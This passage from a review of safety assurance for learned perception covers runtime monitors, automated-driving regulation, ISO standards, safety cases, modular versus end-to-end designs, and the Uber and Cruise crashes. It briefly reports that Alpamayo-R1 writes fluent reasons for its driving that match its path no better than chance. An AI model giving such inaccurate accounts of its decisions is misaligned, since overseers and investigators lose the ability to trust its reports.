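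Slowing down gives the robot more time to gather images and reduces the force of a collision, but a car moving slowly on a motorway is a hazard. The robot can avoid stopping by switching to a simpler controller, but only if that controller uses information the fault hasn't affected. A simple lane-keeping rule that uses the same dazzled camera will steer just as badly.

Robot arms can often try again after a failure. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 trials in which a real robot packed reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, predefined recovery movements corrected 13 of those 15, and no false alarm set off a recovery. Podolinsky and colleagues' predictor also estimates the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help software choose whether to retry, stop or call for help. They demonstrated corrections on a few tasks but did not measure how often the corrections work.

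False alarms are a problem even when the fallback is safe. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they cause needless shutdowns and can lead operators to ignore warnings. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the robot reacts, but this delays the reaction. At ten images a second, waiting for five alarms takes half a second, and a car at 72 km/h travels 10 metres in that time.

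The time available to detect a failure and respond varies between robots. VLA-TuG takes about 0.1 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and the simulated arm it monitors plans a new movement every 400 milliseconds, so software can cancel a movement before it starts. RoboMonitor takes about 200 milliseconds, which is fast enough for packing reels. A car travelling at 72 km/h would cover 4 metres during that delay, in addition to the 29 metres it needs to brake hard. Dario and colleagues' landing system is meant to work from 3 nautical miles to about 150 metres from the runway. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second would have about 80 seconds to respond to an alarm at the far end of that range and about 2 seconds at the near end.

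## What evidence do regulators and standards require?

Regulators mostly require a manufacturer to argue that its product is safe and to support that argument with tests, records and proof that the company manages risk properly. They do not require makers of road vehicles or factory machines to explain how a perception network reaches its output. Aviation guidance comes closer to requiring such an explanation.

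### The UN rules on automated driving

The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions with much the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, and they accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls global technical regulations non-binding templates, because each country decides whether and how to write them into its own law.

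China is already basing a national regulation on the draft, with more detailed provisions, according to its representative's remarks in session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online registry of vehicle regulations. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving as of May 2026. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) and is collecting views on new voluntary guidance until 31 July 2027.

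UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027 because of the objection period that the United Nations opened in July. A country can also accept No. 185 but give notice that it won't apply the rules when they take effect.

No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but only if the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain. It therefore covers a car that drives itself on the motorway and prompts a person to take over at the exit.

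The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control risk throughout the life of the driving system. An auditor checks the management system, and the accompanying guidance, which the UN forum may adopt in March 2027, affects how demanding that check will be. Summaries by GlobalAutoRegs describe two July proposals to loosen the wording. One replaced an expectation that the company actively maintain competence through structured training with a reference to having and maintaining training plans, which are much easier to produce than a competent workforce. The other changed "effective communication channels" to "communication channels", with the stated aim of streamlining the text.

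The manufacturer also writes a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the global regulation's general standard as a competent and careful human driver, with no single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that standard, and the guidance does not rank any single approach above the others. Two companies could therefore define this driver differently, and the authority would have to judge whether each definition is strict enough.

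Manufacturers must show that the simulators they use for evidence are credible, and authorities audit whether the chosen scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Low winter sun is clearly foreseeable, but the banners that PilotNet had come to depend on in Las Vegas are less so. A British paper from September, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, identified gaps in the assessment rules: some requirements in No. 185 have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions match no requirement.

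After sale, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports significant safety events. The European Commission has tested measures that might give early warning, using recordings that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as riskier than a piece of normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. A direct-perception network could output both measures. But if a car calculates them from its own faulty estimates, the monitoring will miss the same dangers as the car. A fault can also affect many cars at once, because they run the same network. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

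### Do the UN rules require a readable network?

None of these duties requires a list of detected objects or a network whose workings a person can understand. The requirement to avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects applies to how the car drives. This makes "detect every pedestrian" less of a problem, because a tester can put a pedestrian in front of the car and see whether it stops, whatever the network outputs.

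Object categories still matter when someone has to choose the tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), an annex lists animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some other experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They left the proposal for a later meeting.

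End-to-end systems may get requirements of their own. In October 2026 Japan presented a paper on driving systems that use one AI model for everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the paper lists flexible responses and less need for detailed maps as advantages. It lists three concerns: how the systems decide is hard to see, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues and discuss whether these systems need specific requirements before drafting amendments. This implies that the adopted text contains no such requirements.

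The group that will consider this first meets on 7–11 December 2026 in The Hague and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Its terms of reference require proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. Requiring every manufacturer to be able to reproduce a recorded decision would fit those terms better than a rule only for end-to-end systems, which would be hard to reconcile with them.

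Regulators have also not settled how to handle retraining. Guidance that the UN forum adopted in June 2024, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that updates from AI functions not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" instead, which would regulate how a company handles data, training, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need to re-approve model updates. However, training TaxiNet further on one weak spot lowered its overall pass rate, and the Dutch approach would work only if the company's own tests reliably caught such a drop before release.

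A British paper considers approving a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. One audit could then cover several vehicle types, which would suit a supplier such as Wayve, whose software Nissan plans to use. But the paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker would struggle to defend its safety case if it couldn't examine the network it buys.

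### European approvals

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble, these systems are too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. A 2026 amendment adds specifications for automated valet parking.

The information form that accompanies an application may be the part of these rules that comes closest to requiring details of the software's internal design. A working draft by the European Commission (2021) has headings for an outline of the software architecture and for how the system's driving logic is implemented. The maker of a modular system could describe a detector, a tracker and a planner there, while the maker of an end-to-end system could draw one box and describe how it trained the network.

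Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that approval under this regulation does not resolve the uncertainty about such vehicles. The article builds on the sociologist Burrell's three reasons why algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to read them, and machine learning works in ways that don't match human reasoning. Eriksson adds that some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle meets an open environment, so nobody can fully inspect it in a laboratory. The regulation deals with this by restricting where the vehicle may drive, requiring scenario tests of the whole system's behaviour, and moving part of the checking onto public roads and into the period after sale. In Eriksson's view, this makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

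The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of a risk limit that could be suitable. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this by driving alone, which supports the point about uncertainty. No approval process could wait that long. The objection about the public does not justify refusing approval until the uncertainty is gone, since that would mean never approving any such vehicle. It is more practical to restrict the operational design domain until the evidence grows, and to make it easy for the authority to withdraw approval. Both measures depend on the manufacturer reporting failures promptly.

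Tesla's supervised driving software led to a dispute about a different kind of approval. Because a person has to supervise the software, it falls outside No. 185 and Regulation 2022/1426, which cover systems that do the whole driving task. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the general rules for this kind of driver assistance, including validation and monitoring in use.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (30 April 2026) that an unelected committee, meeting in private in Brussels, could within weeks allow hands-off driving in European cities and on rural roads based on a single national decision. The process it describes resembles the one in Article 39 of the EU's general vehicle-approval law. Under that article, one country can provisionally approve technology that doesn't fit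 existing rules if the manufacturer supplies test results and shows at least equivalent safety. The approval is valid only in that country until the Commission authorises it, although other countries may choose to accept it earlier.

On 30 June the Council announced that it had written to EU transport ministers about the software, citing a crash in the United States as a sign of a gap in European oversight. These objections concern who decides and who can check the evidence, and they don't show that the software is unsafe. But outside researchers can't confirm its safety if only Tesla and the authorities can see the test results.

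### One failure under four standards

Regulations leave much of the engineering detail to voluntary standards. The network that estimates an 18-metre gap as 45 metres in low winter sun is again an example.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, which means that people can rarely prevent the harm). A total of 10 puts the hazard at level D, which has the strictest requirements. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. Hitting a stationary vehicle on a motorway scores 3 for severity, and motorway driving is common enough to score 4 for exposure. If nobody is watching the road, controllability scores 3 and the hazard is at level D. With an attentive driver who would nearly always brake in time, controllability might score 2, and the level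 would be C.

The standard lets designers split a level-D requirement between independent parts. For example, a camera system and a radar system might each meet level B, or one part might meet level D so that the other needs no safety rating. This is one reason a car can contain a large network that nobody has certified to a high level. The split is valid only if one fault can't disable both parts.

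ISO 26262 works well for a hardware fault that corrupts a weight in the network's memory. It fits the low-sun failure badly, because every part worked as designed. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose a weakness in the design. They then improve the function, restrict its use, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for hazardous conditions that nobody has listed yet, which is usually the harder task for a perception network, and argue that few remain.

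ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs. It requires engineers to derive safety requirements for the network, manage its training and test data throughout their life cycle, analyse its errors, and keep monitoring it after release. In the low-sun case, they would have to specify how many images the data should contain for each height of the sun, and show that the collected images match those numbers.

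UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product. It lists many topics that the case must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark for driving or prescribe a type of perception. To handle low sun, for example, a manufacturer could use radar, keep the car off the road at certain hours, or retrain the network, and an assessor might accept any of these if the evidence supports it.

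None of the four requires a network that people can interpret. But they make it harder to justify a system by its average error alone, because engineers have to identify the hazard, the conditions and the evidence separately.

### A safety case for a distance estimate

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives a structure for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its role. It has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces a claim and the evidence for it.

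Suppose a direct-perception network estimates the gap to a stationary vehicle in the car's lane. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and takes ten images a second. Once the estimated gap is 40 metres or less, it brakes fully until it stops, which takes about 29 metres on a dry road. The engineers might require that the estimate exceed the true gap by no more than 3 metres, but allow the network to break that limit in up to three images in a row.

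In the worst case, an allowed error of 3 metres delays the braking until the true gap is 37 metres. The car can travel up to 2 metres before its next image, and three bad images cost another 6. That leaves

40 − 3 − 2 − 6 = 29 metres,

which is just enough to stop. The table shows the rest of the argument in outline.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | This module only has to prevent collisions with vehicles in the lane | Hazard analysis of the whole car | Another module must handle people and fallen loads |
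| Requirements | Errors within the stated limits leave room to stop | The calculation above | Wet roads and slow brakes |
| Data | The images cover the operational design domain | Image counts by weather, light and vehicle type, with laser-measured gaps | Conditions nobody thought to count |
| Training | The chosen network suits the task | Training records and comparison with other designs | Engineers may have tuned it to the development images |
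| Verification | The final network meets the requirement on images its developers never saw | 3,000 recorded approaches without a violation | The recordings may resemble the training data too closely |
| Deployment | The network performs equally well in the car | Tests with the car's own cameras and computer, plus a runtime monitor | A dirty lens, or errors on ordinary-looking images |

The requirement does not allow for brake delay. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, the car travels another 6 metres and the braking threshold must rise to 46 metres. This is easy to correct because the outputs are distances. A laser scanner can check every estimate, and engineers can use simple arithmetic to work out whether a perception error would lead to a collision. The network in *DeepDriving* would probably fail the requirement, because even its average error for the car ahead was more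 than 3 metres.

The data claim is probably the weakest. Engineers can count images by weather and time of day, but not by a condition they don't know matters. If the network judges distance by the shadow under the vehicle, then the height of the sun, the colour of the asphalt and the vehicle's ground clearance all affect the estimate. Editing the shadow in test images would reveal this dependence, and the engineers could then collect the missing cases. In this safety case, an explanation helps engineers find gaps in the tests but doesn't replace the tests, because knowing what the network uses doesn't tell engineers how large its errors can be.

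For an end-to-end policy, the engineers would have to write the requirement in terms of the braking command. They could keep most of the structure, but they could no longer check the output directly with a laser scanner, and a late command could have many more causes.

### Machines with a separate safety sensor

Makers of industrial robots and driverless trucks often avoid this argument by leaving the learned network out of the safety function. The network uses camera images to find the parcel and plan the movement. A separate safety-rated laser scanner monitors the floor around the machine, and a separate circuit slows or stops the machine if anything enters a protected zone.

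Such a scanner is a simple form of perception without object recognition, since it responds the same way to a person's leg and a cardboard box. Its makers can therefore specify exactly what it must detect, for example any object above a certain width, within a certain range, that reflects at least a certain share of the light. No equally exact specification exists for "a person" in a camera image. The scanner also tests itself and has a known response time.

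The response time determines the size of the zone. The usual calculation, from the standard ISO 13855, has the form

distance = K × T + C,

where K is a person's approach speed (1.6 metres per second for walking), T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far the person could reach before the sensor responds. If T is 0.5 seconds and C is 1.1 metres, the zone must extend 1.9 metres from the hazard.

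Another standard, ISO 13849, rates safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. Scanners commonly have performance level d, which allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. Engineers testing a network would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 340 years for one robot, to support even the lower requirement. This comparison somewhat favors the scanner, because its rating covers faults in the device but not objects outside its detection limits. For example, a scanner at ankle height can miss a person leaning in from above.

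Separation also lets the maker retrain the network without reopening the safety argument, provided that argument never relied on the network. However, the machine also stops for boxes, so some work is lost. The scanner doesn't help with hazards inside a zone where a person is meant to be, such as a shared workbench. Makers limit speed and force there, but a knife in the gripper can still injure someone within those limits.

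The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, gives manufacturers another reason to avoid machine learning in safety functions. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and similar systems built into a machine. Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves. It is arguable whether the wording covers a network whose weights are fixed before sale, because its behaviour was learned but no longer evolves.

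The regulation also requires the control systems of such machines to record data on safety-related decisions, keep it for a year, and let people correct the machine so that it stays safe. Recording the inputs and outputs would seem to be enough to meet the first requirement, since the regulation does not require the reasons behind an output.

### Learning assurance for aircraft

Aviation's existing rules for software are stricter. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, trace the code back to a requirement, and show that their tests exercise the code. They can do this for the program that runs a neural network, but they can't trace a requirement such as finding the runway to any single weight in the network.

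EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, developed a process called learning assurance. Its guidance of March 2024 covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2), and leaves more autonomous systems (Level 3) for later. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications and ways for applicants to show that they meet them.

In learning assurance, the applicant first defines the conditions in which the network must work, in measurable terms. For a network that finds a runway, these might include distance, approach angle, light and type of runway marking. The applicant then shows that the data cover those conditions completely and in suitable proportions, keeps the training and test data independent, and estimates how well the trained model will perform on new data. Finally, the applicant tests the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's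 computer, because the conversion can change its outputs. The steps for requirements and data are similar to those in AMLAS.

EASA also asks for explainability, which it divides by audience. Engineers, authorities and investigators need information about how the system was developed and why it behaved as it did. Pilots need a shorter explanation while they can still act on it. The applicant identifies who needs an explanation and chooses a method for providing it. In its guidance, EASA also asks for a measure of confidence in the output, a check that inputs stay within the defined conditions, and recordings for later analysis.

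This goes further than the vehicle rules, but it does not ban networks that people can't interpret. An applicant might offer heat maps for engineers and a confidence figure for the pilot. Both need testing to show whether they are useful, and a method can be called explainable without passing such tests. Some heat-map methods fail the random-weights test, and the position monitor in Dario and colleagues' landing system did hardly better than rejecting images at random. An authority could reasonably ask for these test results before accepting a method.

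### Should the law require explanations?

People who want a legal duty to explain usually point to accidents. One concern in Japan's paper is that investigators may be unable to find the root cause. Without it, the manufacturer can't show that it has fixed the fault, and an injured person may be unable to prove that the vehicle was defective. Approval authorities also have to decide whether a failure in one place is likely to recur elsewhere. If they learned that a car had reacted to a shadow, for instance, they would know to check other roads with low sun.

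The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people who deploy them to interpret the output. But the Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws, which the Commission must update with the Act's requirements in mind.

In *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars*, Surden and Williams explore how law could encourage machines whose movements are easier for people nearby to predict. Pedestrians normally anticipate a driver's actions by imagining what the driver is thinking, which works poorly with a self-driving car. If the law required predictable movement, a manufacturer could comply by making the car slow down early and visibly, even if nobody could explain its neural network.

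One argument for judging a car only by its behaviour is that behaviour is what injures people. Examiners license human drivers without inspecting their brains. A rule that required readable intermediate outputs might also force manufacturers to keep a modular design, even if another design caused fewer deaths. If the law required a written reason for each decision, a manufacturer could supply one without making the car any safer. Alpamayo-R1 writes fluent reasons for its driving, but they matched the direction of its path no better than chance.

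However, a network can't be assumed to generalise as an examiner assumes a human driver will. If a person stops for pedestrians on a sunny day, the examiner can assume they will also stop for pedestrians beside an unfamiliar banner. Behavioural tests of a network can't cover every such scene, but evidence about what the network relies on can show which further tests to run.

Liability law can address opacity without requiring manufacturers to explain their systems in advance. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove a defect, and a defect is likely, the court must presume one unless the manufacturer can rebut it. This shifts some of the risk of using a network that no one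 can explain from the injured person to the manufacturer.

Courts and investigators would still need evidence, and a duty to keep the camera images and other inputs, along with the exact version of the network, might be more useful than a duty to provide a written explanation. Investigators could then rerun the decision with one thing changed. This would apply equally to modular and end-to-end systems. No. 185 already requires vehicles to carry a data recorder, but a recorder can meet a duty to store safety-relevant data without storing the images. Under the older UN rules for automated lane keeping, the recorder logs events such as activation and requests for the driver to take over. Storing images would raise cost and privacy concerns, and investigators would need access to software that companies prefer to keep secret.

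## Is modular perception safer than end-to-end perception?

Engineers can test a modular system one part at a time, and when it fails, they can often tell from its records which part went wrong first. This helps a manufacturer argue that the system is safe, but it doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. In published comparisons, modular systems tend to do better when training data are scarce or differ from what the robot sees in use, but end-to-end policies did better in some recent tests with more data.

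### Why separate parts might need fewer tests

Engineers can test how a modular car brakes for stopped vehicles one part at a time. They can run the detector on recorded images, run the planner on simulated scenes with perfect detections, and measure the brakes on a track. They can also replace the detector without retraining the planner, but then have to test the combination again because the new detector will make different mistakes.

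Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, turned this into a mathematical argument about how many examples engineers need. Both worked at Mobileye, which sells driving systems built from separate parts. As with the 3/n rule, the number of examples needed to check a system grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the highest acceptable failure rate. A large fleet of cars requires a tiny ε and therefore a huge number of examples, and they see no way to avoid this with a single end-to-end network.

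A modular system may need far fewer if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. Let z₁ to z_T be the events that must coincide, such as a camera and a radar both missing the same car. If each event is at most c times as likely once the earlier ones have happened, then

P(accident) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

With three events that each have a probability of one in a million, and c at 1.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

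Engineers then have to measure only the separate probabilities. The paper uses a more cautious version of the 3/n rule, which gives an upper bound of 4 ln(1/δ)/m after m tests without a failure, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the probability for each of the three parts is below one in a million, engineers divide δ by three and need about 16 million tests without a failure (4 × ln(60) × 1,000,000). Testing a single network directly to the same standard would take around 10¹⁸ tests.

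The argument depends on c being small. If the camera and the radar each miss one vehicle in a million, and the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same vehicle once in 10¹² cases. But if one vehicle in ten million has a shape that defeats both sensors, they miss the same vehicle at least 100,000 times as often. To check c directly, testers would have to collect cases in which the camera failed and count how often the radar failed too. Collecting a thousand such cases would take a billion tests, and could show at best that the radar misses fewer than about one in 300 of them.

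Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a car in a dangerous position than a car elsewhere. They reason that a dangerous car is close and therefore easy to see, and that rare vehicles are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. This is plausible for ordinary traffic but less so for a lorry lying on its side, which a detector will rarely encounter anywhere except across a lane.

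Their formula for the whole system also has a term for accidents that happen even though every part works. They assume this term is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such an accident. Hitting a mattress in the lane also belongs in this term if no part is designed to detect mattresses. To show by testing that the term is below ε, engineers would again need about 1/ε examples.

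The saving comes from needing several independent failures, and a system can get it without naming objects. A direct-perception network that estimates a gap from camera images could be paired with a radar that measures the same gap. Two end-to-end policies with different sensors could also provide the saving if the car brakes whenever either one commands braking, although the car would then brake needlessly more often.

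Later theory also suggests that the value of labelled intermediate steps depends on the task. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that, for models that write an answer in a series of steps, the number of training examples needed does not grow with the number of steps if the examples show every step, and grows at most in proportion if they show only the final answer. But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where learning one step takes many examples and learning the whole task takes none, because two steps together always give the same answer. Both papers concern text generation, so they are only indirect evidence about driving.

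### What the parts fail to pass on

A module passes on only what its designers planned for. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a review of driving research, points out that a detector typically outputs a box and a label and omits the rest of the scene. A box labelled "pedestrian" doesn't record that the person is looking at a phone. If the detector reports only objects with a confidence of at least 50%, the planner receives no information about a shape at 45%, which might have been a good reason to slow down. Engineers can add posture or probabilities to the output, but only if they anticipate the need for them.

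Errors can also accumulate. If five parts in a row are each right 98% of the time, and any error makes the final result wrong, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time. Some parts can correct others, as when a tracker fills in a missed detection. An end-to-end network has successive layers too, but training adjusts all of them to reduce the error in the final output.

Hazards outside the class list are the remaining difficulty. Makers of modular cars usually add a catch-all class such as "other", so safety depends heavily on how the planner treats objects in that class.

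### Explicit vision in video games

Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) tested whether networks act better when given explicit visual information in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* They trained networks to drive a car through a city, ride a dirt bike along a trail, and fight enemies in the game Doom. In the two driving tasks, the networks learned to imitate the driving game's autopilot from 100,000 images (about 3.5 hours of play), then drove 40 routes in areas they had never seen. One network received only the camera image. Another also received data from the game engine, including the depth of each pixel, labels for objects and surfaces, and movement.

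The extra information roughly doubled the success rate in both driving tasks and raised the number of enemies killed by more than 20%. A real robot doesn't have perfect vision, so the researchers also trained a small network to predict the same quantities from the image. Its predictions still helped significantly. A network with the same structure, trained only on the autopilot's steering, needed about ten times as much driving data to perform as well.

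On routes from the training set, all the networks had success rates of 94% to 100%, so explicit vision mainly helped them cope with new places.

The vision network had more supervision than the steering-only network, because it learned from labels for every pixel and the steering-only network had none. The comparison also didn't test a complete modular system, since a trained network chose the steering in every version. Depth and object labels helped most. A depth map doesn't identify objects, so a system without object recognition could get part of this benefit.

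### Finding objects in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison on a real robot. The robot had to find an object, such as a couch or a toilet, in a home it had never visited and stop within a metre of the object. The modular version recognised objects, marked them on an overhead map, and used a trained network to decide where to explore. The classical version used the same map but always went to the nearest unexplored area. The end-to-end version chose each movement directly from its sensor data and an image in which another network had labelled the objects.

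The researchers tried four end-to-end policies in one home and took the best one to all six. The table gives the success rates.

| Policy | Simulation | One real home (10 trials) | Six real homes (60 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, designed for the simulator | 77% | 0% | – |
| With the robot's camera settings | 71% | 0% | – |
| Also with object labelling learned from real images | 61% | 10% | – |
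| Also without reinforcement learning | 48% | 30% | 23% |
| Classical | 78% | 90% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% | 90% |

The paper describes the end-to-end result as a drop in success rate from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes, but those figures belong to different policies. The policy tested in all six homes had a 48% success rate in simulation, so its rate roughly halved.

The main reason was probably that the end-to-end policy learned from raw camera images of simulated rooms, which don't look like real ones. All the policies learned to navigate in simulation, but the modular robot's exploration network saw only the map, which looks much the same in simulation and reality. The test is therefore good evidence that an abstract map helps a robot trained in simulation work in the real world, but weaker evidence about end-to-end policies trained on real images. Gervet and colleagues also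 did not test an end-to-end policy that received only the labelled images.

Five of the modular robot's six failures came from its depth sensor, not from object recognition. Mirrors and television screens can cause false depth readings. The modular robot succeeded 54 times and the classical version 48 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

End-to-end navigation can now transfer much better from simulation to real robots. *Beyond Transformers* (2026) reports that a policy trained in simulation found the right object in 41 of 50 trials on a real four-legged robot. The trials used one indoor setting, five kinds of object and two starting points, and included no modular robot for comparison. As recently as 2025, *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* listed the need for large amounts of data and poor transfer from simulation as a major downside of end-to-end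 methods.

### Driving and grasping since 2025

The amount of training data can change whether a modular or an end-to-end system performs better. In *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025), a modular system with a conventional path planner parked successfully in 59.1% of attempts and collided in 12.2%. An end-to-end network trained on 820 expert manoeuvres succeeded in 17.6% and collided in 35.3%. The original version of the same network, trained for longer on far more data, succeeded in 74.7%.

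A modular system can also have a weak planner. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a camera-based end-to-end policy that outscored PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, on a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes. PDM-Closed received the true state of the scene, so a better detector could not have raised its score. The same researchers had also trained a planner by reinforcement learning, again with perfect information. On ordinary scenes it scored 95.8, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed and 94.8 for the human driver. This suggests that much of the end-to-end policy's advantage came from learning to plan, which a modular system can do too. However, the end-to-end policy had extra simulated training data, and these tests are only partly closed-loop.

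Adding perception modules to a trained network doesn't guarantee better planning. *MAP* (2025) switched off the outputs of several modules in an existing driving system and found that planning became only slightly worse.

For robot arms, a modular system has recently matched or beaten a leading VLA. In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined pretrained networks for depth, grasping and object recognition with a planner that works out the whole movement in advance. They compared it with π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 trained further on 350 hours of robot demonstrations. In trials by an outside team, the modular system succeeded at least as often, in similar or less time. In five of the nine tasks in a simulated benchmark of 9,000 episodes, it beat every end-to-end model that had not trained on similar data.

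The modular system captured the scene once with a calibrated stereo camera, while π0.5-DROID used ordinary images from two cameras and kept taking new ones as it moved. The modular system needed no robot demonstrations of its own, but its networks had already been trained on large datasets. Most of its failures were unstable grasps, which it couldn't correct because it carried out its plan without capturing the scene again.

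A modular design doesn't always help. *GeoMind* (2026) tested modular agents and end-to-end policies on the same tasks with the same random starting conditions. The modular agents also had low success rates, and they had trouble both identifying the target and turning that information into a movement.

### Working out which part failed

Even in a modular system, engineers need a rule for deciding which stage caused a failure. *NovaPlan* (2026) attributes each failure to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. If the depth estimate is distorted and the tracker then produces a useless path, the failure counts against depth estimation. By this rule, object tracking had the highest failure rate (20.0%), followed by depth estimation (12.9%).

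An early error may not be the one that causes the failure, though. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) analysed 65 failures of a real robot and attributed 57 to carrying out the movement and none to segmentation (outlining the objects), although one example showed an incomplete outline. Engineers can test a suspected part by replacing its output with the correct one and running the system again, as Fremont and colleagues did when they gave TaxiNet's controller the true position.

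With an end-to-end policy, engineers can usually sort failures only by what the robot did. *TANDEM* (2026) classed 76.0% of π0.5-DROID's failures as semantic errors, but engineers can't tell from that label whether the network misread the instruction, misidentified the object or repeated a familiar movement. A system with an explicit planner had no semantic errors, and nearly all of its failures occurred while grasping, handling or placing objects.

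The scoring method can also bias the result. *Mind2Act World* (2026) warns that automatic scoring rules alone would overstate how often end-to-end policies fail because of memory or reasoning, since a misremembered item is easier to spot in a task record than a faulty movement is in a video.

### The Uber and Cruise crashes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found from the car's logs that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away and could have stopped in about 30 metres.

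The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an "other" object with no history as stationary, and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Once it detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms.

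Investigators used the logs to identify specific design faults, including the discarded history, the delay, and the failure to allow for pedestrians away from crossings. The logs showed that the classifier's output kept changing, but not why. Uber then changed the software and reported that, in a simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors.

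Object recognition was part of the problem here. A system that tracked occupied space without classifying what was in it might have kept her earlier positions, which showed her moving towards the car's lane.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise's side, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact. A camera had her legs in view, but the software did not correctly identify or track her.

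The records therefore showed why the car moved off, but not how often the software would misjudge other unusual collisions. Readable records also help only people who have access to them, and Cruise's first report to federal regulators left out the dragging.

### Tesla's crashes and Waymo's flooded roads

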